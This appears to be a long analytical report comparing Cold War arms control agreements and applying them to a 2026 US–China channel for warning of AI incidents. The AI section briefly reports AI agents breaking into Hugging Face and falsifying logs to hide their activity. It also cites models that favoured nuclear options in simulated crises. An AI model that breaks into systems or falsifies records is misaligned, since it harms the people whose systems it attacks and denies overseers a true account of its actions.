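SALT I did not need inspectors, because satellites could see silos well enough. Coe and Vaynman contrast it with a 1964 American proposal to freeze the number of missiles, which would have needed inspections and failed. But the Soviet Union was well behind in 1964 and had caught up by the time of SALT. Moscow could have rejected the earlier freeze simply because it would have locked in an American lead, which weakens the comparison.

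The two rounds of INF talks make a better comparison, because the countries and the weapons were the same. In the first round, the Americans asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviets refused. As a deal came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to study stealth technology and radar. They nicknamed their plan "Fruit Loops", since it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

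Soviet leaders were moving the other way, towards accepting more inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, argued against letting inspectors see Soviet divisions in Europe because they would "see all that shame", meaning disorganised troops. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to suspect that the armed forces were hiding incompetence more than military secrets. In 1987 Soviet negotiators offered, perhaps partly as a bluff, to let inspectors inside the missile factories, which was more than the Americans now wanted.

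The compromise gave inspectors wide access to places where the banned missiles had been and very little elsewhere. The Americans still worried about spies, so their new inspection agency had a deputy director for counterintelligence, whom the head of the FBI chose.

The two sides were still arguing over verification in November 1987, after they had settled which missiles to destroy. This is good evidence that disagreement over inspection could have prevented the treaty. It does not show that inspection caused the first round to fail, because they also disagreed then about British and French forces and about whether American missiles should be in Europe at all. By the second round, the American missiles had arrived and the Soviet Union had a new leader, so better inspection terms were only one of several changes.

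### How the treaty ended

The treaty survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. Six of the new states had sites open to inspection, and four of them (Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan) took an active part. The ban had no time limit, but the right to inspect lasted only 13 years and expired at the end of May 2001. After that, each side had to rely on its own intelligence to check compliance.

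In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied the charge. On 20 October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave, and in December his administration gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019 and Russia suspended its own a month later. The U.S. withdrawal took effect on 2 August.

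The treaty's inspections would probably have missed the 9M729 even if they had not expired. The permanent inspectors watched only factories that made certain ballistic missiles, and a cruise missile could be made elsewhere. Short-notice visits covered only declared sites. Inspectors also could not have settled the dispute over the missile's range by looking at it, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. Inspections might still have made cheating harder, and the regular contact might have helped the two governments discuss the missile earlier.

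American intelligence found the violation without inspectors. The larger failure was that Washington then spent more than four years accusing Moscow without changing Russia's behaviour. In the models that Coe, Vaynman and others use, a state that catches its rival cheating can punish it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to respond seriously to violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF dispute partly supports this view.

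Withdrawal was also a poor punishment, because it freed Russia to deploy openly the missile it had been denying. Pifer, in *RIP INF*, argues that Trump did not have to leave. The treaty covered only ground-launched missiles, so the United States could have responded with missiles on ships and aircraft while keeping the ban in place. This might not have worked, but Russia would have faced some penalty for the violation. Woodworth (2019), who had been the deputy American negotiator, saw a wider shift in American policy away from arms control and towards deterrence alone.

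### The countries outside the treaty

By 2019 both signatories also had reasons to want the banned missiles for use against other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) described Russian arguments for leaving the treaty to deploy intermediate-range missiles against neighbours such as China and in response to American missile defences in Europe. *The INF Treaty*, an article from the U.S. National Defense University, says the Russian violation set off the crisis, but the growth of other countries' missile forces had also changed the conditions in which the treaty operated.

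Snidal argued that a third country can make a deal easier, because two states that cooperate may both gain relative to it. A ban can have the opposite effect. The United States and Russia each gave up a weapon that China could go on building, so both fell further behind China in that weapon even if neither cheated. Under a ceiling, they might have been able to respond by raising the limit, but the ban left them no room to adjust.

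British and French forces had caused less trouble because they were fairly small and Moscow had long-range missiles that could deter both countries. But China's missile force kept growing, and many American bases in Asia came within its range.

The obvious remedy was to bring China into the treaty, but China would have had to destroy a large part of its missile force, and the United States had no comparable missiles in Asia to give up in return. Reagan's 1981 offer to the Soviet Union had the same weakness, because the United States had not yet deployed its Pershing II missiles in Europe.

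## What separated the successes from the failures

The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years, although the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and both sides had to admit inspectors. The hotline has lasted longer without requiring either government to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Successes this different cannot show on their own which features mattered. They have to be compared with failures, because a feature that is equally common in both does not explain why some agreements succeeded.

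### Three early attempts

In a 2023 study for CNA, McDonnell listed U.S. attempts to cooperate with a great-power rival on nuclear security, then compared one failure, one success, and one attempt that began well but collapsed. He counted an attempt as a success if the two governments had reached an agreement, open or tacit, and were abiding by it. All three cases fall between 1955 and 1966, when officials were still learning how to deal with the other side.

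He asked seven questions about each case, most of them yes-or-no. The first was whether it succeeded. The rest were whether American officials thought cheating would be easy to hide, whether cooperation seemed likely to favour one side, whether officials were thinking years ahead, whether both sides saw a common threat, whether the American departments agreed with one another, and whether more than two states decided the outcome.

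Open Skies was the failure. On 21 July 1955, at the Geneva summit, President Dwight Eisenhower surprised the Soviet delegation by proposing that each country give the other a complete plan of its military sites and let the other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev rejected the idea over dinner that evening.

Cheating would have been obvious, because it would have meant refusing a flight. The problem was that the Americans would have gained much more than the Soviets, who already knew where the main American bases were, while American planners knew little about the Soviet interior. Eisenhower understood this. That February he had told his advisers that talk of disarmament reminded him of Carthage, whose citizens gave up their arms because of a Roman promise and were then attacked by the Romans. The day before his speech in Geneva, he told the British that the United States would lose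 nothing by allowing the flights.

Eisenhower was also competing for public opinion. Over lunch he got Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister and an old wartime comrade, to agree in principle to inspections of large installations, but he did not mention aircraft. McDonnell suspects that Eisenhower wanted Moscow to publicly reject something it had seemed to favour, but thinks Eisenhower would have honoured the deal if the Soviets had accepted.

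The mixed case began in March 1958, when the Soviet Union said it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to start one. The Pentagon thought a pause would hurt the United States militarily, while James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, thought it would preserve an American lead. Eisenhower decided in favour of a pause that August. Both countries then rushed to test before it began. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in early November, after the Americans had stopped, but Eisenhower did not resume testing in response.

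American officials had expected seismographs to catch most secret tests. But by January 1959, data from their last underground tests suggested that the planned network could reliably detect only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, instead of 5. A government could hide a test as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans wanted more monitoring stations and more inspections, but in June 1961 Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he would accept at most three inspections a year. American intelligence thought the Soviets had probably not cheated, because getting caught would have done them too much political damage. Even so, Robert Komer, a White House official, argued that the growing risk of secret Soviet tests was the strongest military reason for the United States to test. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

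The success was an understanding about nuclear weapons in NATO. The United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries for the allies to use in a war, and was considering a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO members. Moscow objected above all to the fleet, which would have brought West Germany closer to having its own nuclear weapons. In October 1965 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, hinted that his government might accept the existing arrangements if the Americans dropped the fleet.

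Washington could give up the fleet fairly easily. President Johnson had inherited the plan, believing that Kennedy and Congress wanted it, and lost interest after winning the 1964 election. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave the allies a committee for discussing nuclear plans instead. In November 1966, even though the Vietnam War was under way, the superpowers agreed on wording that neither expressly permitted nor prohibited the existing arrangements. It became the first article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty almost unchanged. China had tested its first bomb in October 1964, and Cameron thinks signs of an Indian weapons programme finally persuaded both sides to compromise.

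### What three cases can show

McDonnell concluded that relative advantage, time horizons and the ease of hiding cheating drove the outcomes. The table below gives his answers, with separate entries for the beginning and end of the moratorium.

| | Cheating hard to hide? | No advantage to either side? | Officials thinking long term? | Common threat? | US departments in favour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
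| Open Skies, 1955 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Moscow refused |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Mostly | Began |
| Test moratorium, 1961 | No | No | No | No | No | Collapsed |
| NATO nuclear sharing, 1964–66 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the end | Agreed |

Long-term thinking is the only factor that matches the result in every row. It is also the hardest to separate from the result, because officials may stop thinking long term once they expect to fail. In February 1959 the American diplomat Douglas Dillon told a White House meeting that Washington had at first wanted an agreement on testing, but had come to believe the Russians would not sign an acceptable one, so propaganda now came first. The deadlock over inspection largely caused the short-term thinking in this case.

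The ease of hiding cheating and support within the American government each match the outcome in three of the four rows, though McDonnell left the second factor out of his main finding. He is also inconsistent about relative advantage in 1958, writing in one place that experts had not agreed on who would gain from the moratorium and in another that the United States stood to gain more. If the second is right, the moratorium began even though one side was expected to gain more, and he admits he is puzzled that Moscow proposed it.

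McDonnell chose his three factors because they matched the outcomes in these cases, so the same cases cannot be used to test them. He also relied mainly on American records. Two states decided the outcome in every case, so his advice to keep the number of countries small comes from theory rather than from comparing the cases. His conclusions are best treated as reasonable suggestions to check against other agreements.

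The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 came less than two years after the testing moratorium collapsed, and it involved the same countries and the same weapons. Unlike the moratorium, it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify because seismographs could miss them. Easier verification was probably only part of the reason the treaty succeeded, since the Cuban Missile Crisis had also frightened both governments in the meantime.

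### Promises too vague to break

The agreements of May 1972 provide a closer comparison. Four days after their navies agreed on rules for encounters at sea, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations, which rejected efforts to gain unilateral advantage. In June 1973 they added the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which required the two governments to consult urgently if a dispute anywhere seemed to risk nuclear war.

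That October, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Soviet leaders had learned of the plan a few days earlier and flown out the families of Soviet personnel, but they did not warn Washington. After both superpowers sent arms, Brezhnev threatened to act alone, and the Americans raised their nuclear alert without consulting him.

Each government could still claim to have kept its word. The 1973 agreement left obligations to allies untouched, so Moscow could say it was only helping Egypt and Syria. Brezhnev had proposed joint action before he made his threat, and he could call that proposal consultation. Nobody had defined "unilateral advantage" either. After the war, American diplomats drew Egypt away from its alliance with Moscow, which seems at least as much of an advantage as a Soviet arms shipment.

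The naval rules survived the same war. An officer could see whether a ship had aimed its guns, and the other navy could look at photographs of the encounter. But photographs could not establish whether a country was shipping arms to protect an ally or to gain an advantage.

But vague wording was probably only one reason the declarations failed. The superpowers cared far more about their influence in the Middle East than about making close passes at each other's ships. They would almost certainly have refused to sign a precise rule, such as a ban on sending weapons to Egypt or Israel. They may have chosen vague language because they did not agree.

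### A precise ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was much more specific. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for use as weapons, and to destroy any they had. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969, so it was asking Moscow to give up only what it had given up itself.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, Soviet leaders expanded their weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated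 meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

Satellites were little help because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. The convention also allows work on dangerous germs for defensive purposes, so even an inspector would often have had to judge what the work was for. This uncertainty could both hide cheating and feed suspicion. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too.

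The convention is still in force, although by McDonnell's definition it failed between the superpowers. The United States could tolerate strong suspicions of Soviet cheating partly because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons regardless of what the Soviets had in their laboratories. An agreement can therefore last even while one side is violating it on a large scale.

### Did the agreements only serve the search for advantage?

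All these comparisons assume that the two governments mainly wanted to make themselves safer. Some historians doubt this, and think American officials often used arms control to limit the weapons in which the Soviet Union was strong while leaving American strengths alone.

The historian John Maurer divides American officials of the Nixon years into cooperative and competitive arms controllers. Cooperative ones, such as chief SALT negotiator Gerard Smith, wanted each side to be able to retaliate after any attack, so they favoured limits on multiple warheads and missile defences. Competitive ones, such as defence secretary Melvin Laird, wanted to keep the American lead in both as far as possible. Maurer, like some other historians, thinks SALT steered the competition towards technology.

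A 2025 article, *Negotiating Primacy*, extends this argument to the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, which produced the 1991 START I treaty. American officials said they wanted "strategic stability", arms control theorists' term for a situation in which neither side has much reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for new weapons. According to the article, Reagan's officials applied the idea selectively. They called large Soviet land-based missiles destabilising and paid much less attention to the growing accuracy of American submarine missiles and cruise missiles.

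This mattered because the two countries' forces were so different. By an American estimate, in 1980 the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles, compared with 24 per cent for the United States. A limit on those missiles could therefore apply equally to both countries but mainly constrain the Soviet Union. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan privately, "We want to affect their force structure." A Soviet general complained that the Americans had found a new concept of stability, "namely, Soviet heavy missiles".

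The final treaty was closer to the American position on most of the main disputes.

| Issue | American position in 1985 | Soviet position in 1985 | Result in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons in space and missile defence | No new limits | Limits as a condition of any treaty | No new limits; Moscow stated that it might leave if the Americans left the ABM Treaty |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Special cuts | No special cuts | The Soviet Union halved its force, from 308 to 154 |
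| Long-range cruise missiles on ships and submarines | No limits | A ban | Outside the treaty's limits; separate pledges of no more than 880 nuclear ones each, without verification |
| Long-range cruise missiles on aircraft | Allow them | A ban | Allowed, under generous counting rules |
| Mobile land-based missiles | A ban | Allow them | Allowed |

The treaty's counting rules looked nearly equal but could have unequal effects. Each of up to 150 American bombers counted as carrying ten cruise missiles, although the main type could carry 20, so the United States could deploy 3,000 missiles and count only 1,500. Each of up to 180 Soviet bombers counted as carrying eight missiles instead of 16, so the Soviet Union could deploy 2,880 and count 1,440. But Soviet analysts expected their country to deploy only about 1,600. They estimated that under the treaty limit of 6,000 warheads each, the United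 States could field 8,336 and the Soviet Union 7,380.

### Why the side that lost ground might still sign

These figures fit poorly with McDonnell's argument that great powers do not sign agreements that would clearly weaken them relative to a rival. Soviet officials knew that START I would leave their country behind the United States, but their government signed it.

The Soviets may have agreed to the treaty because they expected to do worse without it. An estimated gap of 956 warheads may have looked better to them than an unrestricted arms race. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's last defence secretary, thought the Soviets were trying to limit cruise missiles at sea because they could not match the American technology. If he was right, the treaty could leave the Soviet Union behind the United States, but less far behind than it would have been otherwise.

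Defenders of arms control can also reply that an agreement may make both sides safer while giving one of them an advantage. Suppose a treaty makes war less likely, which is worth 5 to each side, but also shifts the balance of forces, so that the United States gains 2 and the Soviet Union loses 2. In total, the Americans gain 7 and the Soviets gain 3. If each side subtracts r times its rival's gain from its own, as in Snidal's formula, the Soviet Union values the treaty at 3 − 7r and signs if r is below about 0.43. Without the safety benefit, it would lose 2 and refuse. The American pursuit of advantage can therefore explain why the terms were lopsided, but not, on its own, why Moscow accepted them.

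START I gave each side some protection against a first strike. It cut the number of warheads allowed on heavy Soviet missiles to 1,540, too few to aim two at each of the American silos that existed in 1979. In return, the Soviets kept their mobile missiles, which the Americans would have struggled to find and destroy. But the treaty did little to limit the accurate submarine missiles that Moscow feared.

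Cameron argues that both superpowers used arms control to contain dangers to their shared dominance, including the spread of nuclear weapons and unrest at home and among their allies. American leaders also had to convince their allies that the United States would still defend them. In his account, new weapons helped reassure the allies, which gave them less reason to build nuclear weapons of their own. An American technological lead could therefore support an agreement that also served Moscow, because neither superpower wanted a nuclear-armed West Germany.

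This argument seems persuasive for the 1960s, when the German question was still dangerous. It also gives officials a convenient excuse for almost any new weapon, since they can say that the weapon reassures an ally. Cameron acknowledges that the American lead had little clear military value and that the weapons created some of the instability Schelling had warned about. The allies' own records might show better than American ones whether they needed a new generation of accurate missiles to feel safe.

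### What documents could settle the dispute

Jervis (2001) argues in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that behaviour alone rarely reveals a government's motives, because hope of gain and fear of loss can lead to the same hostile act. He therefore recommends that scholars study the archives. If fear drove both sides, their private papers should show that officials saw their own conduct as defensive and would have welcomed steps to stabilise the situation.

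Even a frank memo that shows an official seeking an advantage may not show what the advantage was for. Jervis uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. Khrushchev seems to have put missiles in Cuba partly to increase pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which looks aggressive. But he may have wanted that pressure mainly to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to protect the East German government, which looks defensive.

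The most useful records would cover moments when officials had to choose between advantage and safety, as in the American discussions of mobile missiles. Officials acknowledged in private that these missiles were much more likely to survive an attack, which should have made them stabilising by Washington's own public standard. They still objected to the Soviet ones because the United States had no effective way to target them. This is strong evidence for the competitive reading, although by November 1987 most of Reagan's arms control advisers favoured giving way and only the Defense Department opposed it.

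Soviet records would matter just as much. If minutes showed that leaders accepted START I because they expected it to reduce the danger of war, the defenders of arms control would have a stronger case. If leaders talked mainly about an arms race they could no longer afford, the competitive reading would look stronger. Historians would also need to know who was trying to persuade whom. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, urged Reagan to make a dramatic proposal that would "put you on the side of the Angels". Haig was worried about the peace movement and getting the defence budget through Congress, so his memo shows what he thought would move the president, and not necessarily everything he wanted from the talks.

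On the evidence so far, the competitive reading explains American aims in START well. It is much less convincing for the 1966 nuclear-sharing deal, in which the United States gave up a fleet it no longer wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which both sides feared.

### The agreements compared

The next table compares twelve cases. "Equal effect" means the terms would have helped or hurt both sides about equally in practice. "Observable conduct" means the other side could see the relevant behaviour. "Cheap detection" means the other side could show a violation without sending inspectors. A "professional channel" is a standing group of specialists who ran the agreement or dealt with complaints. "Shared fear" means a danger that both governments recognised and tried to avoid together. Several entries are rough judgements.

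| Agreement or proposal | Equal effect | Narrow scope | Observable conduct | Cheap detection | Professional channel | Shared fear | Effect on balance of forces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Lasted |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Roughly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Small | Lasted |
| Nuclear-sharing deal, 1966 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None | Led to the 1968 treaty |
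| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Roughly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Lasted |
| SALT I, 1972 | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Large | Limits mostly kept |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Moderate | Missiles destroyed; ended in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Large | Cuts carried out |
| SALT II, 1979 | Disputed | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Large | Never in force |
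| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | On paper | Yes | No | No | No | Weak | Unclear | In force, but secretly broken |
| Basic Principles, 1972, and Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | Disputed | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | None directly | Little effect in October 1973 |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Disputed | Yes | Partly | No | No | Weak | Disputed | Collapsed |
| Open Skies, 1955 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Weak | Large | Refused |

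In every agreement that both sides largely kept, each side had a realistic way to catch the other cheating, either because violations were easy to detect or because inspectors could look for them. Three of the five failures lacked any such way. The other two, Open Skies and SALT II, show that being able to detect cheating was not enough. Moscow refused Open Skies because of what the United States would have learned from its flights. SALT II failed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and a dispute over what counted as equality.

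Whether an agreement affected both sides equally is a less reliable guide to whether it succeeded. The pattern holds for agreements that did not limit weapons, but the INF Treaty and START I both required more of the Soviet Union, and both sides carried them out. Gorbachev's government signed both, so a change of leadership may have made up for the unequal terms, though two treaties under one leader are too few to tell how often that happens.

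Shared fear does not consistently separate the successes from the failures either. Both governments dreaded nuclear war when they signed the declarations of 1972 and 1973, but that did not settle what they should do about Egypt. Fear seems to have helped more when it concerned something specific, such as a collision at sea or a West German nuclear bomb. Many of the successes had a professional channel, but the test ban and the nuclear-sharing deal did not, and SALT II failed despite having one.

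The agreements with little or no effect on the balance of forces were also mostly narrow and easy to check, so we cannot tell from twelve cases which of these features made agreements succeed. Governments also tend to sign agreements they expect to be able to keep. The table includes only one proposal that never became an agreement, and it omits ideas that officials dropped before presenting them to the other side.

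## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for warning each other about AI incidents. The agreement doesn't limit weapons or require inspectors, so it resembles the Cold War agreements that were easiest to reach. The two governments still took almost three years to reach it.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi Jinping seemed serious about an emergency line for AI when American and Chinese leaders met in Woodside, California, in 2023. The next year, a large American delegation went to talks in Switzerland with high hopes. People who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. The officials soon turned to the export controls that Washington uses to keep advanced chips out of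 China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials view any American proposal for limits "as being a trap".

By Sullivan's account, the Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after the AI company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that it alarmed both governments. The change was sudden. As late as May, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI policy centre in Washington, saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. The Cuban Missile Crisis had similarly made the United States and the Soviet Union more willing to accept a direct communications line, although Mythos did not bring anyone close to war.

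On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and American officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington later that week.

### What the two governments have said

Biden and Xi made the first relevant statement when they met in Peru in November 2024. They agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication. This wording covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it is narrower than the agreement the Los Angeles Times describes, which would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A president who personally ordered a launch would comply with the statement even if the warning of an incoming attack had come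 from a faulty AI system. The War on the Rocks article treats such warnings as one of the main dangers, and cites research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, tended to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises.

The two governments' 2026 statements were broader and differed slightly in wording. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the September texts below.

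| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI"; next exchange "by November 2026" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI"; next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel, September | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
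| Military decisions, November | Bessent on television: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Xi, as reported by state media: the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text did not use it. Taken literally, it might exclude the AI agents that caused trouble in 2026, since they were not superhuman in general. The difference is probably harmless because Trump uses the term for all AI, but it would help if the two governments agreed on the wording before they define an incident.

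According to the White House text, the two sides have established the dialogue but have only agreed to establish the channel. Bessent used similar language about the channel in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By late November, neither government had publicly announced that the channel was working.

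The November understanding has even less support in writing. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described the result to the American broadcaster CNBC the next day. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued that day, as published by Xinhua, covers nuclear risks, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court, but does not mention AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese state media account, has Xi speaking of human control over AI in general, not of military operations.

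Bessent also gave two versions of the rule in the same interview. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then spoke only of major operations. In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Czech news site Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. The answer would greatly change what the rule requires, because a general's single approval in the morning might let software choose thousands of targets.

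### The missing parts

The 1963 hotline agreement specified the cable route, the equipment and who would pay for each part. Each of the published 2026 texts contains one sentence about the incident channel.

| Part | What Washington and Moscow settled | What Washington and Beijing have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Trained operators, who passed messages to the leader | Nothing |
| What triggers a message | The leader's judgement; from 1971, certain accidents and warnings as well | "Incidents", which Bessent calls serious ones |
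| What a message must say | Anything the leader chose; later, set details for missile launches | Nothing |
| How each side tests the line | Hourly test messages | Nothing |
| How fast a message moves | Prompt delivery to the leader; immediate notice of dangerous accidents from 1971 | Nothing |
| Whether the other side must reply | No duty to reply in 1963 | Nothing |

The two governments may have settled some of these details privately, and neither has much reason to publish the address of a secure terminal. But companies will need to know what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term covered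 a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.

Two experts gave VOA quite different thresholds for sending a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A similar attack on a Chinese platform would require a message under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's.

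A low threshold would give the staff regular practice. It would also produce more messages about the weaknesses of each country's systems, which both governments may want to keep secret.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, argues that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. The superpowers eventually had risk reduction centres for routine notices and a separate hotline for leaders. The press has compared the US–China channel to a "red telephone", which suggests a hotline, but the American proposal in New York sounded more like a risk reduction centre. One office could handle both routine notices and urgent messages if its staff had clear authority to alert the president at any hour.

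### The government may not know

The superpowers promised to report accidents with nuclear weapons, which their own armed forces controlled, but most leading AI systems belong to companies. Triolo points out that both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them before they could agree on when to notify each other. He suggests that technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators could run the channel.

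A warning about an AI incident therefore depends on a company and both governments. The company must notice that something has gone wrong, work out that its own system is responsible and tell its government. Officials there must decide that the incident is serious enough to report, and the other government must pass the warning to whoever is defending the affected network.

The Hugging Face attack shows how long it can take just to find out who was responsible for an incident. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Washington could not have learned this from OpenAI until a week after the attack ended. A faster line would deliver messages sooner,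 but most of the delay in July came before OpenAI knew that its agents were probably involved.

Companies may also be slow to report what they know. A report could lead to lawsuits or new regulation, and a company might worry that the details officials passed to Beijing would expose its trade secrets. The Chinese government can probably compel its companies to report more easily than the US government can, but a firm that expects punishment still has a reason to stay silent.

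The country affected by an incident may often notice it first, so the channel should let governments ask about incidents as well as report their own. The American and Russian risk reduction centres have allowed such questions about cyber incidents since 2013. If Chinese officials found an intrusion from an American company's servers, they could ask the US government about it before concluding that it was an attack, even if the US government hadn't known about the intrusion until they asked.

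### Would the other side believe it?

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks a hotline would be "a step in the right direction". But he wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A government could launch a cyberattack and then report it as a private company's accident.

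Soviet officers could check what Johnson told Kosygin about the *Liberty* against the movements of American ships. An American explanation of an AI incident would be harder to check. Chinese engineers could compare it with the traffic on their own networks, but they could not see why an agent in California had acted as it did. The AI company's records might help, though sharing them could reveal how the model works. The records might also be wrong, since VOA reports that the agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

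What happened after the message would probably be the most convincing evidence. If the intrusion stopped within minutes and the Americans told the Chinese which accounts to block, Chinese officials would have some reason to believe them. They would have less reason if the agents had already copied what a spy would want. As with missile launch notices, neither government could safely treat the channel as a substitute for its own defences.

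### Calls that went unanswered

The United States and China opened a telephone line between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake. President Clinton tried to phone President Jiang Zemin, who did not take the call for several days. After the aircraft collision near Hainan in 2001, American diplomats in Beijing struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority.

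The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link of their own in 2008, but the problem continued. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that hotlines to China had sometimes rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere.

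Chinese officials do sometimes accept calls. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, the top American officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not planning an attack. Biden and Xi also agreed to resume high-level military contacts in November 2023, after China had suspended several of them over an American politician's visit to Taiwan. But the refusals in 1999 and 2023 are especially worrying for an AI channel, because each time American officials wanted to explain something their own forces had done, and Chinese officials refused to talk in protest. If an American company's AI agents damaged a Chinese hospital, Chinese leaders might be as angry and as unwilling to take a call.

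Soviet leaders generally treated their hotline differently. In 1967 Kosygin started the exchange himself, and he used the line to press Johnson when Soviet allies were losing. Soviet leaders wanted direct access to the American president, partly because it confirmed their standing as equals. Chinese leaders have more often treated access to themselves as something to grant when relations are good. At sea, they have also been cautious because they do not want to make American surveillance near China safer.

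That reason hardly applies to AI. Beijing has little to gain from making an accident by an American AI agent more dangerous, because the added danger would not keep American companies away from anything China wants to protect. Xi also supported an AI line in 2023, before the incidents of 2026 made it urgent. So there is some reason to expect Beijing to use this channel more willingly than the military ones, especially if technical staff can reply without asking a senior leader. A dispute over Taiwan would test that expectation much better than another friendly summit.

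### Is human control separate from competition?

In his CNBC interview, Bessent said competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding on military decisions. He said the rule that a human must take part in launching a major operation had "nothing to do with competition". He also said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

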